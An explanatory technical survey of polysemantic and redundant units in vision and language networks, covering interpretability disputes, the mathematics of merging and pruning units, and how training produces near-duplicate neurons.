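Under recursive generalisation, two stimuli share a unit because the network treats them as similar, whereas under superposition they share it because they rarely occur together, so the grouping is largely arbitrary. If the groupings are arbitrary, a separately trained network should pair cats with something other than cars, while groupings based on similarity should recur. Researchers could test between these explanations by matching polysemantic units across networks, which neither the V-shape rereading nor the early matching studies did.

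### The retrained InceptionV1

Cammarata concedes that the original InceptionV1 has a problem in its late layers. When he and his colleagues first studied the last layer, they could interpret almost none of its units. He blames the architecture, which made the late layers overflow, and weak visualisation tools, which made them look even less coherent.

Cammarata tested this explanation by retraining the network with architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. He kept the training data and network size the same. He rates 99–100% of the units in the new last layer as easily interpretable, and reports that versions of very different sizes also remained interpretable throughout.

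The change is large even though the network's size and data were fixed, so something other than a shortage of units must have caused much of the mixing of unrelated features in the original network. This is evidence against the idea that a network of this size has too few units to keep them separate.

The 99–100% figure is much weaker evidence than the human experiments because it is Cammarata's own assessment, presented without a scoring rule or independent raters. A rater who expects to find one description per unit may find one more readily than someone who doesn't know the hypothesis. Cammarata has put the network online, so other researchers can check individual units. A fairer comparison would have raters judge a mix of units, random directions and learned directions from both the original and retrained networks, without knowing which is which.

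### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning unit is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he doesn't think the work significantly changes the overall picture of interpretability.

The objection has force because almost any collection of images shares some property if the description is general enough. "Pointed things" covers cats, cars, flames and pool tables, but it also covers many objects that might not excite the unit. A description has to exclude what doesn't excite the unit as well as cover what does. The dobermann and the snail help here, and synthetic V shapes with no fur, metal or eyes would help more. A loose standard would also raise the score of random directions, so Cammarata's count needs them as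 a baseline too.

Cammarata agrees that the share of units with one meaning depends on the definition and on how many weak activations the rater considers. He included a number in the essay mainly because early readers felt lost without one. To objections like Nanda's, he replies that the exact count matters little compared with why stimuli share a unit. He thinks a unit with two or three meanings should count as one unit with a few meanings, which the network groups because it treats them as similar.

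That answer makes the claim easier to defend, but also weaker. If a unit may have several grouped meanings, Cammarata and his critics can agree on what excites it and disagree only about whether the grouping is arbitrary. Similarity "from the network's point of view" needs a separate measurement, such as whether the stimuli already produce similar activation vectors in the previous layer. Otherwise, the only evidence that the network treats two stimuli as similar is that they excite the same unit.

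Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that researchers may understand part of what a unit does but can't guarantee that they understand all of it, since a unit for pointed objects could play a quite different role in combination with another unit. In the passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata responds that explanations constrain each other as in a crossword, so each unit becomes easier to understand as researchers explain the units around it. This gives a reason to expect progress but doesn't provide the guarantee that Nanda asks for.

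### A good description and a good direction

The dispute involves two questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the stimuli that activate a unit share a single description. The second is whether a direction that combines several units would describe the network's computation better than single units do.

Finding a description for a unit doesn't rule out superposition. In the example with feathers, wheels and lettering, someone might notice that feathers and lettering both consist of fine parallel strokes, and relabel the first unit as a stroke detector. Even if that label were accurate, the next layer would still have to combine both units to tell feathers from lettering, and feathers together with wheels would still look like lettering.

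Individual units can have clear meanings even when a direction that combines them is also useful. Suppose one unit detects V shapes, another detects fur, and the next layer recognises cats by adding the two. The cat direction then lies halfway between the two units. Net2Vec would show that the combination predicts cats better than either unit alone, and a sparse autoencoder might well give cats their own direction. Cammarata would call this composition, and he would be right that each unit has its own meaning.

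The better description depends on how later layers use the two units. If 50 later units all weight V shapes and fur equally, a single cat direction with 50 connections can replace 100 connections from single units without losing anything. If the 50 units weight them in different proportions, the cat direction leaves out differences that matter, and describing the single units is more accurate. Researchers can tell which description is better by reading the weights, or by changing the activations along each candidate direction and measuring the effect on later layers.

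Most of the evidence from vision networks addresses only one of these questions. Colin and colleagues showed that learned directions are more recognisable than units and about equally influential, but did not show that directions predict the next layer's behaviour more simply. Cammarata's V shape describes a unit's stimuli. His claim about the car-to-dog circuit concerns computation, so it is the more important of his two reinterpretations, but it covers only one circuit.

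### Neurons in language models

Studies of language models in late 2026 have started to measure what units do as well as what activates them. Neurons in these models belong to fully connected layers and don't scan an image, so the results can't be carried over directly to convolutional networks. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that a model's prediction error rose by only 2.9% when they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero. By tracing neurons' inputs and outputs, they also found that most have a single role or one that far outweighs the others, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the zeroing test on 23 models. For each token, the unit of text that a model processes, larger models needed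 a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic, 2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, and most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A model can therefore spread a fact over many neurons even when the individual neurons are readable.

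## How redundant units are identified and how common they are

Researchers identify redundant units by comparing units' responses over a dataset, their incoming weights, or their outgoing weights, or by removing a unit and checking whether the network still works. These tests often disagree, so estimates of how common redundant units are depend heavily on the test.

### Merging two units

Merging removes a unit but hands its contribution to another one. Suppose units i and j have responses h(i) and h(j), and a unit in the next layer gives them the weights a(i) and a(j). If h(j) equals s times h(i) on every image, then

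a(i) · h(i) + a(j) · h(j) = (a(i) + s · a(j)) · h(i)

Unit j can be removed without changing the network's output if s · a(j) is added to unit i's outgoing weight to each unit in the next layer. In the earlier scaled pair, where s is 4/3 and the readout weights are 2 and 1, merging gives the first unit a weight of 2 + 4/3 = 10/3. The vector (3, 4) still gives 3 × 10/3 = 10. In a convolutional layer, each outgoing weight is a small grid of numbers, and the grids are added entry by entry.

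Suppose now that the responses are only similar, so that h(j) = s · h(i) + c + e. Here c is a constant, which the next layer's bias can absorb, and e is whatever remains. Merging then changes the next layer's value by a(j) · e. With the best choice of s and c, the average squared error is

a(j)² · σ(j)² · (1 − r²)

where σ(j) is the standard deviation of unit j's response and r is the correlation between the two units. Replacing unit j with its average response, without merging, gives an error of a(j)² · σ(j)². Merging therefore leaves 2% of that error when r is 0.99, 19% when r is 0.9 and 75% when r is 0.5. A correlation of 0.9 sounds high, but the typical size of the error is still 44% of what it would be without merging. Errors from many merges also accumulate, and later layers can magnify them.

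Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Data-free Parameter Pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, derived a limit on the error that requires only the weights. Let ε be the difference between the two units' incoming weights, including their biases, and X the layer's input. ReLU never enlarges a difference between two numbers, so the responses differ by at most the length of ε times the length of X. The average squared error of merging is therefore at most

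a(j)² · ‖ε‖² · (average of ‖X‖²)

One pruning method repeatedly merged the pair of units with the smallest a(j)² · ‖ε‖². In a network trained on handwritten digits, it removed 420 of the 500 units in a fully connected layer, and accuracy fell only from 99.06% to 98.35%. Removing 420 units at random reduced accuracy to 91.37%. In a small spam classifier, the method failed completely when it did not add the merged units' outgoing weights together.

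Even this procedure selects some units that are not duplicates. The product a(j)² · ‖ε‖² is small when the units have similar incoming weights, but also when unit j has tiny outgoing weights and hardly affects the network.

### What comparisons of responses can miss

Correlation between responses is the easiest test of redundancy to apply. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) also requires two units to be on and off for nearly the same inputs before they are merged.

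Neither criterion is sensitive to rare stimuli. Suppose two units both respond with 1 on the same 10% of images and 0 elsewhere, except that one also responds to a rare stimulus in another 0.1% of images. Their correlation is 0.994, and only one image in a thousand turns one unit on but not the other. Merging them would remove the network's only detector for the rare stimulus.

Pairwise correlation also misses redundancy that involves three or more units. If one unit's response is the sum of nine independent responses of equal variance, its correlation with each is only 1/3, yet the nine together predict it perfectly. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) compares measures of pairwise, linear and nonlinear redundancy in networks trained on unlabelled images. The pairwise and linear measures had a correlation of 0.90, so they usually rank networks similarly, but at any given level of pairwise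 redundancy, the linear measure found more.

Two units can also share information about a label without duplicating each other. For example, a unit that detects whiskers and a unit that detects pointed ears both help to identify a cat. As the digit classifiers in *Shannon observables* (2025) trained, the digit became readable from more individual units, and the information depended less on any particular one. These units are redundant with respect to the digit, but they may still respond to different strokes.

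### What comparisons of weights can miss

Comparing incoming weights requires no images, but researchers first have to remove the scale of the weights, because otherwise identical units can differ in scale. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) rescales each unit's parameters to a standard length and then compares units by the sets of inputs that activate them. A common alternative is cosine similarity, which is 1 for weight vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

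Units with perpendicular weights can still respond identically. If two inputs to a layer always have the same value, a unit with weights (1, 0) and a unit with weights (0, 1) give the same response to every image. So when one layer has redundant units, comparing weights can miss redundant units in the next layer.

Conversely, units with identical weights may not be redundant, because their biases can differ. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) come from the same filter, but their difference rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, a response neither unit can produce alone. *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations* (2016) notes that convolutional networks can benefit from such repeated filters.

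Two units with similar outgoing weights have the same effect on the next layer, but they may detect different things. *CUP* (2019), which introduces a compression method, points out that one unit can replace two with equal outgoing weights only if it computes the sum of their responses. A single ReLU unit usually can't. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) add up to the absolute value of x, which a single ReLU unit can't compute. Units with identical responses can also have completely different outgoing weights. Still, *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) reports that including outgoing weights as additional evidence helped to find similar units.

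### Prunable units and redundant units

Ablation tests only how much the network relies on a unit. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) distinguish this from redundancy. They call a unit prunable if removing it barely changes the network's output, and redundant if its response is a weighted sum of other units' responses in the same layer. Redundant units therefore include more than near-duplicates. For example, a unit that sums nine others is redundant.

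Casper and colleagues proved that each property can occur without the other. Start with a network whose last hidden layer has responses u and outgoing weights θ, then double the layer's width in one of three ways:

- Copy every unit and give the copies outgoing weights of zero. The copies are both redundant and prunable.
- Add units with unrelated responses and give them outgoing weights of zero. These are prunable but not redundant.
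- Copy every unit and split the weights into (θ + b)/2 and (θ − b)/2, where b is large. The copies are redundant but not prunable.

In the last case, if θ is 1, b is 10 and u is 2, the two copies contribute 5.5 × 2 = 11 and −4.5 × 2 = −9, which add up to the original 2. Deleting the second copy changes the result to 11, while merging the copies keeps it at 2. An ablation that omits the compensating step can therefore make an exact copy look indispensable.

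To measure prunability, Casper and colleagues set random units to zero and estimated how many they could remove before 20% of the predicted labels changed. To measure redundancy, they counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in a layer's responses, and treated the remaining units as redundant. They applied both measures to networks from a quarter to four times their standard width.

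In almost every kind of network, the number of prunable units, the number of redundant units, or both more than doubled each time the width doubled. In ResNet18 and Inception-v3, a later version of InceptionV1, the number of prunable units grew much faster than the network, while the number of redundant units grew at about the same rate. Individual layers varied, with no consistent trend by depth. Among AlexNets that differed only in their starting weights, some gained mainly prunable units from the extra width and others gained mainly redundant ones.

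Most of the extra units can still be non-redundant despite this growth. Suppose 100 of a layer's 512 units are redundant, and 250 are redundant after the width doubles to 1,024. The number of redundant units has grown by a factor of 2.5, but the layer has gained 150 redundant units and 362 non-redundant ones.

It is also unclear how much of the growth comes from training. Casper and colleagues argue that both counts would only double in untrained networks, but for redundancy they assume that the units' responses are uncorrelated. Each 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has only 27 inputs, so before ReLU the layer's responses can span at most 27 dimensions. At least 37 units in a layer of 64 would then be redundant, and at least 101 in a layer of 128. If both layers used all 27 dimensions, the number of redundant units would grow by a factor of 2.7 without training. ReLU adds dimensions, but principal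 components with small variance may still fall outside the 95%. The same rule can count a useful unit as redundant if its responses vary little.

### Near-duplicates in convolutional and fully connected layers

Small convolutional networks have few filters with nearly the same weights. In *Reducing Duplicate Filters in Deep Neural Networks*, RoyChowdhury, Sharma and Learned-Miller (2017) trained fully connected and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the first layer's width from 100 to 1,000 units. They linked units whose weights had a cosine similarity above a threshold and treated each linked set as one group.

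At a threshold of 0.9, the fully connected layers with 100, 500 and 1,000 units formed 91, 277 and 356 groups. If one unit per group were enough, 9%, 45% and 64% of the units would be surplus. These shares are probably too high, because two dissimilar units can end up in the same group through a chain of links. In the convolutional networks, near-duplicates were uncommon in the first layer and absent from later ones. At strict thresholds there was almost nothing to merge, and at looser ones the filters differed enough that merging them reduced accuracy.

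Similar responses appear to be more common than similar weights. In *Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress*, Wang, Šikić and colleagues (2025) paired the units in each layer of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 by their responses and found many correlated pairs. They then compressed the network by grouping units with similar weights and replacing each group with its average.

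When Wang and colleagues halved the size of each layer by averaging grouped units, the variance of the responses fell so far that they had to correct it to preserve accuracy. They call this variance collapse, and it is evidence that the grouped units were not exact copies. If N responses each have a variance of 1 and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is (1 + (N − 1) · r)/N. The average of four exact copies therefore has a variance of 1, but the average of four units with pairwise correlations of 0.5 has a variance of 0.625.

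*Centripetal SGD for Pruning Very Deep Convolutional Networks with Complicated Structure* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2019) introduced another compression method, which trains chosen filters to become identical so that they can be merged. This method would be unnecessary if ordinary training already produced enough exact copies.

Wider layers seem to contain more units with similar responses. *Unit Impulse Response as an Explainer of Redundancy in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (Sathish and Sheet, 2019) compared LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, with a version that had ten times as many parameters in each layer. When both networks were given an image with a single bright point, more of the larger network's responses were highly correlated. Swapping one unit's responses between images also reduced the larger network's accuracy less. The swapping result is weaker evidence, because each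 unit in a wider layer usually supplies a smaller share of the next layer's input, whether or not it has a duplicate.

### Why easy pruning does not show duplication

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Vedant Nanda, Speicher and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of units in the last layer before the output, and trained a new linear readout on that subset for a different task. (Vedant Nanda is not the Neel Nanda who criticised Cammarata's essay.) The table gives the share of units they could discard and still reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

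| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flower species | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| WideResNet50 | 2,048 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

Width made a large difference. When Nanda and colleagues retrained ResNet50 with only eight units in this layer, nearly all of them were necessary.

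The ResNet50 row shows that these units can't all be duplicates. A random 10% of the layer is enough for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but the readout for the flowers requires 80%. If the other 90% of units only repeated the first 10%, that 10% would be enough for the flowers too. Most of the units that aren't needed for CIFAR-10 therefore carry information used in another task. Even within one task, the lost accuracy was concentrated in a few classes, so the average can obscure losses on specific classes.

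*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) describes a test that masks 10%, 50% and then 90% of a layer's activations and measures how much of each feature remains. Less remained of complex features than of simple ones, so a single redundancy figure for a layer doesn't reflect the large differences between its features.

The fact that merging units works better than deleting them doesn't prove that they are duplicates either. In *Cut Less, Fold More*, Saukh, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared merging with deletion on more than 1,000 trained networks, most of them ResNet18s. Merging usually preserved more accuracy, especially under heavy compression, although the advantage sometimes vanished or reversed. They also proved that, for any weights, replacing all the units one would otherwise delete with their average never produces a larger total squared change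 in the weights than deleting them. For example, replacing the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) with zeros gives a squared error of 2, and replacing both with their average, (0.5, 0.5), gives an error of 1.

### Why not one unit with larger outgoing weights?

If merging two identical units costs nothing, why would a trained network keep both? Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, posed this question after finding many apparent duplicates among neurons that recur in separately trained language models. In one case, 105 neurons responded to the marker at the beginning of a text. They suggested five possible answers:

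- Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, may favour spreading the work. Two outgoing weights of 1 cost 1 + 1 = 2, while a single weight of 2 costs 4, though the extra neuron's incoming weights also add to the penalty.
- Dropout may reward spare copies. In these models, however, it acted on the layer's output and not on individual neurons.
- The neurons may be leftovers that were useful earlier in training and that training failed to remove.
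- The neurons may share a common feature but also respond to different rare ones.
- Each neuron may compute the same feature with its own independent error, so that together they give a more accurate estimate.

Gurnee and colleagues then compared the neurons' weights and found very few exact duplicates, which they took as support for the last two answers. But neurons with different weights can still respond alike when their inputs are correlated, so the scarcity of duplicates doesn't show that the differences matter to how the model works.

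This result is about language models. In the closest check in vision, RoyChowdhury and colleagues searched for near-duplicate filters and also found few in convolutional layers, but they used small networks and did not start with units that respond alike. A full counterpart would compare the incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights of the most strongly correlated units in a large image classifier, such as the floppy-ear units in GoogLeNet.

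### What each explanation predicts

The five answers fall into three families, which predict different results when researchers merge similar units and examine the remainder e.

| Explanation | Answers from Gurnee and colleagues | Predicted observation |
|---|---|---|
| Training creates copies or fails to remove them, for example near symmetric weight settings | Leftovers from earlier in training | Merging changes almost nothing, and the number of copies depends on the starting weights and the course of training |
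| The network benefits from several similar units | Weight decay, dropout, averaging of independent errors | Stronger regularisation produces more similar units; if the benefit is averaging, e looks like noise and merging costs a little accuracy on all kinds of image |
| The units do different work, as rotated families of detectors do | Different rare features | e follows a recognisable property of the image, and merging harms the images that have it |

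Merging neurons can't always separate the first two families, because weight decay or dropout might favour exact copies, which merge as cleanly as leftovers do. Separating the two families requires training the same network with different amounts of regularisation and counting the copies each time.

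## How training can create copies and keep them

Training might leave similar units in a layer because nothing separates them. Two identical units receive identical updates, so gradient descent alone can't make them differ. But random starting weights almost never produce identical units, so this explanation also needs a process that makes different units alike.

### Why identical units stay identical

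Take a network with one hidden ReLU layer and a single output,

f(x) = Σ a(i) · ReLU(w(i) · x + b(i))

where w(i) holds the incoming weights of unit i, b(i) is its bias and a(i) is its outgoing weight. For one image x, let δ be the rate at which the loss changes with the output. The gradients for unit i are

- for a(i): δ · ReLU(w(i) · x + b(i))
- for w(i): δ · a(i) · x if the unit is active, and zero otherwise
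- for b(i): δ · a(i) if the unit is active, and zero otherwise.

δ depends only on the network's output, so it is the same for every unit. Two units with equal incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights therefore have equal gradients. Gradient descent changes both by the same amount at each step, so they stay identical throughout training.

Suppose two units each have incoming weights (1, 0), no bias and an outgoing weight of 1. For the input (2, 1), each responds with 2, so the output is 4. If the target is 10 and the loss is half the squared error, δ is −6. The gradient is −12 for each outgoing weight and (−12, −6) for each set of incoming weights. With a learning rate of 0.01, both units move to incoming weights of (1.12, 0.06) and an outgoing weight of 1.12.

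The outgoing weights have to match too. If they are 1.5 and 0.5, the output is still 4, but the incoming weights become (1.18, 0.09) and (1.06, 0.03), which point in different directions.

Choosing the images at random doesn't separate the units either, because their gradients match on every image. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, prove this for any hidden layer of a feed-forward network, including convolutional ones. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, extend the result to momentum and Adam, if the optimiser is restarted when the copies appear. Uniform weight decay also keeps identical weights identical, because it shrinks them by the same factor, although the 2025 paper mentions weight decay as a possible exception.

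With ReLU, plain gradient descent also preserves copies that differ only in scale. If one unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight are all s times another's, with s positive, its gradients are also s times as large, so the ratio never changes.

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that units that start out different never become identical in finite time under gradient flow on a smooth loss, although they can keep getting closer. Gradient flow is an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The proof doesn't cover ReLU, but it suggests that training from random weights should produce near-copies at most.

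### Splitting a unit

Splitting, the reverse of merging, turns a unit with response h and outgoing weight a into two copies with outgoing weights λa and (1 − λ)a. Together they contribute λa · h + (1 − λ)a · h = a · h, so the loss stays the same and provides no pressure to merge them.

Splitting also preserves critical points, the settings at which every gradient is zero. Each copy's outgoing weight has the same gradient as the original unit's, and the gradients for the incoming weights are λ and 1 − λ times the original, so they are all zero if the original gradients were zero. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, credit Fukumizu and Amari with discovering in 2000 that a critical point of a small network becomes a whole line of critical points in a network with one more unit. Şimşek and colleagues count these lines and their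 higher-dimensional versions, and find that they outnumber the sets of best solutions in networks only slightly wider than their task requires.

Whether copies can separate from such a point depends on whether it is a local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss, or a saddle, where at least one does. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, classify these points for networks with one output and a smooth activation function σ.

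The reason for their result is visible if the two copies move apart in a balanced way. Shift the incoming weights of the first copy by (1 − λ)t · d and those of the second by −λt · d, where d is a direction and t a small number. Weighted by λa and (1 − λ)a, the two shifts cancel, which leaves only the effect of the activation function's curvature:

change in loss ≈ ½ · t² · λ(1 − λ) · dᵀHd

H = Σ (f(x) − y) · a · σ″(w · x) · xxᵀ

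Here y is the target for input x, σ″ is the second derivative of σ, and the sum runs over the training inputs. If dᵀHd is 4 and t is 0.1, separating equal copies (λ = 0.5) raises the loss by 0.005, while separating copies with λ = 2, whose outgoing weights have opposite signs, lowers it by 0.04.

The table covers the splitting of a unit at a local minimum where the loss isn't zero.

| dᵀHd | λ between 0 and 1 | λ below 0 or above 1 |
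|---|---|---|
| Positive for every d | Local minimum | Saddle |
| Negative for every d | Saddle | Local minimum |
| Positive for some d, negative for others | Saddle | Saddle |

Şimşek et al. and Ding, Li and Sun both prove that if the original point was a saddle, every split version is a saddle too. The copies can move together along any path that lowered the loss in the smaller network.

ReLU has no curvature except at its bend, so this formula doesn't apply to it. If no training input puts the unit exactly at the bend, the balanced shifts cancel and the loss doesn't change. Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2024) give a separate test for the bend in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*. They use the slopes of the loss to define "escape neurons", and prove that a critical point without any is a local minimum. In a network with one output, a critical point with even one escape neuron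 is not a local minimum.

Units in an image classifier have many outgoing weights, which give copies more ways to separate. If two copies have equal outgoing weights, the effects of shifting their incoming weights by small opposite amounts cancel to first order. So do the effects of raising one copy's outgoing weight to unit k in the next layer and lowering the other's equally. Together, however, the two changes alter unit k's input in proportion to the product of the shifts. Reversing one shift reverses this effect, so one of the versions lowers the loss unless the average of δ(k) · x over the images that activate the copies is zero, where δ(k) is the rate at which the loss changes with unit k's input.

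At a critical point, these averages are only guaranteed to sum to zero after each is multiplied by its outgoing weight. With one outgoing weight, this means the average itself is zero. But with 256, stable copies require all 256 averages to be zero separately, which is very unlikely unless the network already fits its data perfectly. Martinelli and colleagues cite a similar argument by Petzka and Sminchisescu that stable copies should be extremely rare in practical networks.

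Martinelli and colleagues got results consistent with this in their own small experiments. They trained networks of one to five hidden units to fit a function of two inputs, with 100 to 1,600 random starts for each size. Between 10% and 30% of runs without biases ended with duplicate units, but almost none did when the networks had biases.

### Near-copies with opposite outgoing weights

Martinelli and colleagues also found that training can produce units that are nearly identical but not redundant. In what they call a "channel to infinity", the incoming weights of two units approach each other while their outgoing weights grow in opposite directions. The loss keeps falling, but so slowly that training seems to have reached a flat minimum.

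For example, let z be the shared part of two units' inputs and u a second quantity. One unit computes σ(z + 0.01u) and the other σ(z − 0.01u), with outgoing weights of 50 and −50. Their combined contribution is 50 times the small difference between their outputs, or about u · σ′(z), where σ′ is the slope of σ. For a ReLU away from its bend, the pair contributes u when z is positive and zero when z is negative, which neither unit could do alone.

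The two neurons' responses are almost perfectly correlated, so a search for redundant neurons would probably flag them. But merging them by adding their outgoing weights gives 50 − 50 = 0, which erases the pair's contribution.

Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 small fully connected networks on regression tasks, using random starting weights and smooth activation functions. They counted a run as a channel if the closest pair of incoming weights had a cosine similarity above 0.999, the weights had grown very large, and over 90% of the remaining movement was along the channel. Such runs were common on every dataset, especially when the target function was rough, and reached about the same loss as other runs. The researchers expect channels in convolutional networks too, but have not measured how often they occur there. They note that large steps or a weight penalty would stop the movement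 early, with the pair still computing an approximate gate.

### Units that turn together from small starting weights

Copies can also form early in training if the starting weights are very small. The network's output is then close to zero, so the error on each image hardly depends on the weights. Training therefore pushes units in the same direction if they are active on the same images and their outgoing weights have the same sign. Because their starting weights are so small, the initial differences between these units do little to stop them from becoming similar.

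Suppose two units start at (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001), and training adds (0.3, 0.4) to both. They end at (0.301, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.401), with a cosine similarity above 0.9999. If they had started at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same addition would give (1.3, 0.4) and (0.3, 1.4), with a similarity of 0.49.

*Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) describes this process as "align then fit", in which the units first turn while their weights remain small and only then grow to fit the data. It also notes that earlier proofs needed either vanishingly small starting weights or restrictive assumptions about the data. *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024) proves that, for small enough starting weights, most units in a two-layer network align with a few key directions, though a small fraction may not.

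*An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) calls this grouping condensation. In one of its examples, a network with 100 hidden ReLU units learned a function made of four ReLU pieces. The units first gathered into a few directions, and the number of directions grew as training continued. Condensation therefore produces the most copies early in training, and later training splits many of the groups to fit finer detail. Units that were inactive on every input never changed, because their gradients were zero.

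Xu and colleagues also trained a tanh network with a single convolutional layer of 32 filters on MNIST. Its starting weights had a standard deviation of about 0.00000001. When the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 97.62% on the test images, most filters lay close to one of two opposite directions. The filters' responses were even more alike than their weights.

Standard starting weights are far larger. Xu and colleagues review a theorem about two-layer ReLU networks whose width m grows without limit. Suppose the typical size of an incoming weight times that of an outgoing weight scales as m^(−γ). If γ is below 1, the incoming weights barely change relative to their starting size, so the units keep their random directions. Condensation requires large changes, which occur only if γ is above 1 and the outgoing weights aren't too small compared with the incoming ones. Kaiming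 initialisation, a common choice for ReLU networks, makes the outgoing weights proportional to 1/√m and the incoming ones independent of m. This gives γ = ½, which is in the range without condensation.

The limit is only a rough guide to layers with a few hundred units. Xu and colleagues examined a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and found groups of similar filters, with similar responses, in its last convolutional layer but much less grouping in its first. Such evidence from a large photograph dataset is rare, but they presented it as heat maps and did not count the near-copies. They also looked only at the finished network, so the groups could have formed early, as the theory of small starting weights predicts, or much later for another reason.

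The theory has advanced mainly for shallow networks. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026), for example, adds weight decay to the analysis but still studies two-layer ReLU networks.

### How gradient noise can pull units together

Chen and colleagues propose a process that doesn't need small starting weights. Training usually estimates the gradient from a random batch of images, so each step contains noise. Identical units receive the same noise. When two units differ slightly, the noise changes the difference between them by an amount roughly proportional to that difference, so each step multiplies it by a random factor.

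Suppose each training step multiplies the difference between two units by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The difference tends to shrink even though the average factor is 1.05, because one step of each kind multiplies it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 50 steps of each kind, the difference is about 0.5% of its original size.

Noise can therefore draw units together even where the average gradient pushes them apart. For a single difference θ between two units, Chen and colleagues prove that θ = 0 attracts training if

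L″(0) + ½ · D″(0) > 0

L″(0) is the curvature of the loss at θ = 0 and is negative if separating the units lowers the loss. D″(0) measures how quickly the noise grows with the difference between the units, and it is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If L″(0) is −0.1 and D″(0) is 0.1, then L″(0) + D″(0)/2 is −0.05 and the units separate. Tripling the learning rate raises D″(0) to 0.3 and the sum to 0.05, so the units come together. For many weights, Chen and colleagues give a condition that guarantees attraction, but attraction may also occur without it.

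They tested the idea, which they call stochastic collapse, in two convolutional networks trained on small photographs.

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| Activation function | GELU | GELU |
| Learning rate in the main example | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Training steps in the main example | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Momentum | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

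The VGG-16 had no batch normalisation or dropout. Chen and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU because ReLU's scaling freedom would have made collapse harder to identify. That freedom also preserves copies of different sizes.

They measured how far apart two units were with

distance = 2 · ‖w(i) − w(j)‖² / (‖w(i)‖² + ‖w(j)‖²)

The distance is 0 for identical weights, 2 for perpendicular weights and 4 for weights of equal size and opposite sign. They grouped units as copies if this distance, computed on incoming and outgoing weights together, was at most 0.1. For vectors of equal length, that means a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

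In some layers, nearly all distances settled around 2. In others, a peak near 0 formed during training, and the units fell into large clusters with nearly identical weights. This is direct evidence that units that started out different became similar. Units with similar incoming weights also had similar outgoing weights, so these clusters don't look like Martinelli and colleagues' channels, where the outgoing weights have opposite signs.

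After 100,000 steps, higher learning rates generally left fewer independent units in both networks. In VGG-16, the share of independent units fell sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of units doubles from 256 to 512. This suggests that collapse offset much of the increase in width.

Training longer at a high learning rate had the same effect. At a rate of 0.1, the loss and test accuracy had levelled off by step 10,000, but the number of independent units kept falling up to step 40,000. Networks that stayed at the high rate longer also reached higher test accuracy after the rate dropped to 0.01.

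These results fit the theory, but raising the learning rate doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because it also strengthens weight decay at each step. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the rate fixed and gave some images in each batch random wrong labels, which again left fewer independent units. This is stronger evidence, although wrong labels also weaken the signal that would push units apart. Changing the batch size, which should work like changing the learning rate, had complicated effects that the researchers couldn't fully explain.

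The clusters also contrast with the results of RoyChowdhury and colleagues, who found no near-duplicate filters in the later layers of small convolutional networks also trained on CIFAR-10. The studies differed in network size, activation function and training settings, so whether near-copies appear may depend heavily on how researchers train a network.

### Networks that start with identical features

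In *Beyond Signal Propagation*, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020) gave several units in a network with one hidden ReLU layer the same initial incoming weights, then trained the network on MNIST. Test error rose with the number of copies of each distinct unit, even though backpropagation alone could in principle separate the copies. Adding a little random noise to the copies' starting weights largely removed the problem.

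Their larger test used ConstNet, a convolutional network based on Wide-ResNet. They set nearly all its weights to zero and averaged the input colours into identical channels, so every unit in a layer began with the same response. They then trained it for 300 passes through CIFAR-10.

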